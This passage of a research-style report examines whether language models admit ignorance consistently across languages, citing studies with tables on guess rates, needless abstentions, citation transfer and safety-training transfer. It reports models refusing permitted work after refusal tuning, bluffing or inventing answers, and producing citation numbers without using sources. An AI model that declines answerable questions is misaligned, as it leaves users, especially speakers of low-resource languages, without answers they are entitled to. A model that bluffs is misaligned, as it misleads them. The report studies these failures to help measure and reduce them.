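A developer can also reduce how many questions a model has to decline by helping it use what it learned in English when answering in other languages. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, tried this with facts about Singaporean culture. They first trained models on matching texts so that sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations in English and another language. They then taught the models the facts in English only, and trained them to reason and answer in English before replying in the language of the question.

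Language experts checked the answers to 500 questions. The table shows the share of Gemma-7B's answers that were complete and free of errors:

| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the English facts | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| The same, with search | 53% | 50% | 30% |
| Reasoning in English first | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Reasoning in English, after training on matching texts | 71% | 66% | 60% |

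The full method beat search in all three languages, most clearly in Tamil, where the model made poor use of the passages it received. But the gap between Chinese and Tamil grew from 8 points at the start to 11 at the end.

The experiment measures knowledge rather than honesty, because an answer had to be complete to count and "I don't know" would have been a failure. The model may still have invented answers to many of the 40% of Tamil questions it got wrong. The method also can't help with facts that the model never learned in English, such as most articles of Saudi law in Alrajeh's test.

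Sometimes a model only needs to understand the question better. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), Kang, Hwang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B easy maths problems in ten languages. It solved 29% of them in Swahili, but 88% when its reasoning began with a correct English translation. The researchers then trained a detector to flag misunderstood questions and translated only the flagged ones, about 20% of the total. Average accuracy across languages rose from 81% to 88%, close to the 89% from translating everything. If a model declined questions like these in Swahili, users would miss answers it could easily have given with a translation.

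### Does the training carry over to other questions?

Whether a model trained to admit ignorance on some questions will do so on others is the main point in dispute. Wei and colleagues' results allow a check within English. The models trained only on CRAG, and the guess rates on the other three datasets show what carried over:

| Guess rate | CRAG | NaturalQuestions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
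| Llama before training | 74% | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| Llama after training | 27% | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen before training | 69% | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen after training | 12% | 33% | 16% | 5% |

The training carried over to every dataset, but it made the models less consistent across them. Llama's guess rates ranged from 72% to 88% before training and from 17% to 55% afterwards. Both models still guessed most on NaturalQuestions, which asks for single facts, and least on MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning. They may guess less on multi-step questions because those look harder. If so, training carries over least well to single-fact questions, which most resemble a request for a source.

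Refusal tuning had a much stranger effect on school maths problems. One of the models solved 83% of them before training. After refusal tuning on CRAG, it declined 91% and solved 2%. Training on CRAG seems to have damaged the model's ability to do maths, since ordinary fine-tuning on it, with no abstentions, also cut the share solved, to 16%. Declining may therefore have been the right response for the weakened model rather than a sign of excessive caution. The same model trained with Wei and colleagues' own reward solved 85% and declined 3%.

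*You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier on one English dataset to detect when a language model lacked enough information to answer. On another dataset, the classifier's scores still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. But its final decisions were no better than offering the language model a "cannot answer" option, partly because the cut-off no longer suited the new questions. Similarly, in earlier tests of internal signs of ignorance across languages, the ranking of answers often carried over better than the percentages.

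### Training that undoes abstention

Training for other purposes can also make models less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many lacked necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, the subjects of that training.

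The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer usually made them more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and sometimes made them less likely to. A prompt describing when to decline helped, so the training had not entirely removed their ability to abstain.

This evidence comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and recognising missing information is a different skill from recognising an unknown fact. Models generally did well on the questions that nobody knows the answer to. Still, the evidence shows that a developer can't test for honesty once and assume that later training will preserve it.

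### Does it carry over to other languages?

Most of the abstention training studies described above tested only English, and *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments. The closest evidence on other languages comes from training in related skills.

Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six small models to cite numbered passages supplied with a question. They learned to translate between English and Hindi, then to cite in English, and then to cite in both languages. The table shows a citation score, from 0 to 1, that combines how many citations were correct with how many of the expected ones appeared:

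| | English: before citation training | After English only | After both | Hindi: before citation training | After English only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

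English training improved citation in Hindi for the first three models, though only slightly for Mistral. Llama 3.2 1B ended up citing in Hindi but not in English. It had stopped citing in English during the English-only stage, so learning Hindi didn't cause the loss. Pandya regards this as an anomaly of that model, but the result shows that a model can have a habit in one language and lack it entirely in another.

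The scores can also make a model look better than it is. When Pandya removed the passages Mistral had cited, the citations stayed in its answers, which suggests that it had learned to produce citation numbers without relying on the sources. Llama avoided false statements in English mostly by writing vague replies. Citing a supplied passage is also quite different from admitting that one has no source.

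Refusing harmful requests seems to carry over much better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety training in 44 languages and tests in 60. In the 16 languages left out of the training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often than in the others. However, this training covered dozens of languages, not just English. Refusing harmful requests is also easier to transfer, because a request for help with a bomb is harmful in every language, while a model may need to decline a question in Hausa that it can answer in English.

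Datta and colleagues' detectors have that harder task of predicting whether an answer in a particular language is wrong, and they needed training in the other languages to work well in them. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a similar pattern for post-training in general. Models often did well in languages with plenty of text even when the training mix left them out. Including a language helped more when it had little text available and was unlike the others.

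Researchers at Anthropic have reached different judgements about how far training in good conduct carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

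These judgements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits. How well training carries over may depend on whether it teaches a general reason or a response to a familiar kind of prompt. Thousands of English questions answered with "I don't know" could easily teach only the response. Explaining why an invented source harms the reader might work better across languages, but their experiments on ethical conduct don't establish that. Even a model that had fully learned the reason would still need a usable sign, when working in Hausa, that it doesn't know something.

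### Who pays for too much caution

Needless abstentions do the most harm where a model knows least, because it has few right answers to lose. Wei and colleagues' results show this when compared across two English datasets that they did not use in training. Before training, Llama answered 44% of NaturalQuestions and 11% of MuSiQue correctly, and Qwen answered 28% and 8%.

| Share of right answers lost after training | NaturalQuestions | MuSiQue |
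|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal tuning | 41% | 57% |
| Llama, abstention scored between right and wrong | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen, refusal tuning | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen, abstention scored between right and wrong | 15% | 54% |

In all four cases, the loss was larger on the dataset where the model knew less. Some of the lost answers on MuSiQue were probably lucky guesses, and losing those does little harm. But if the same pattern holds across languages, speakers of low-resource languages will lose a larger share of the useful answers they now get.

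An English speaker who gets "I don't know" can usually search the web, while a Hausa speaker may find little in Hausa and may not read English. A model should therefore try translating the question, or give an answer clearly labelled as uncertain, before declining. For a court citation or a drug dose, declining may still be safer than guessing.

### What a developer would need to show

A developer who claims that a model admits ignorance consistently should publish both the guess rate and the rate of needless abstentions for every language and field tested. These made-up results show why neither is enough alone:

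| | Guess rate, English | Guess rate, Hausa | Needless abstentions, English | Needless abstentions, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 25% | 28% | 8% | 11% |
| Too cautious in Hausa | 25% | 24% | 8% | 55% |
| Bluffs in Hausa | 25% | 60% | 8% | 9% |

The developer should also report calibration in each language and give the results for the worst language as well as the average. It should set the thresholds before the final test, using questions that are not in that test.

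To show that abstention training carries over to languages and fields it didn't cover, the developer must leave some out of the training. Some of the excluded languages should be related to the training languages, and others should have a different script and little available text. Comparing the same model's results before and after the training would show whether it narrowed or widened the gaps. If the model does much worse in the excluded languages, the developer can add them to the training, but will then need to exclude others for the next test.

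The developer should state in advance how large a gap between languages it would accept, then show that the real gap is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test could miss a large gap. Suppose the developer accepts a gap of 10 percentage points, and the model guesses at the same rate in each language, on about 30% of the questions it can't answer. The developer then needs about 360 such questions per language to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 10 points. It also needs a separate set of answerable questions to measure needless abstentions. It should repeat the test after any later training, especially training that rewards only right answers.
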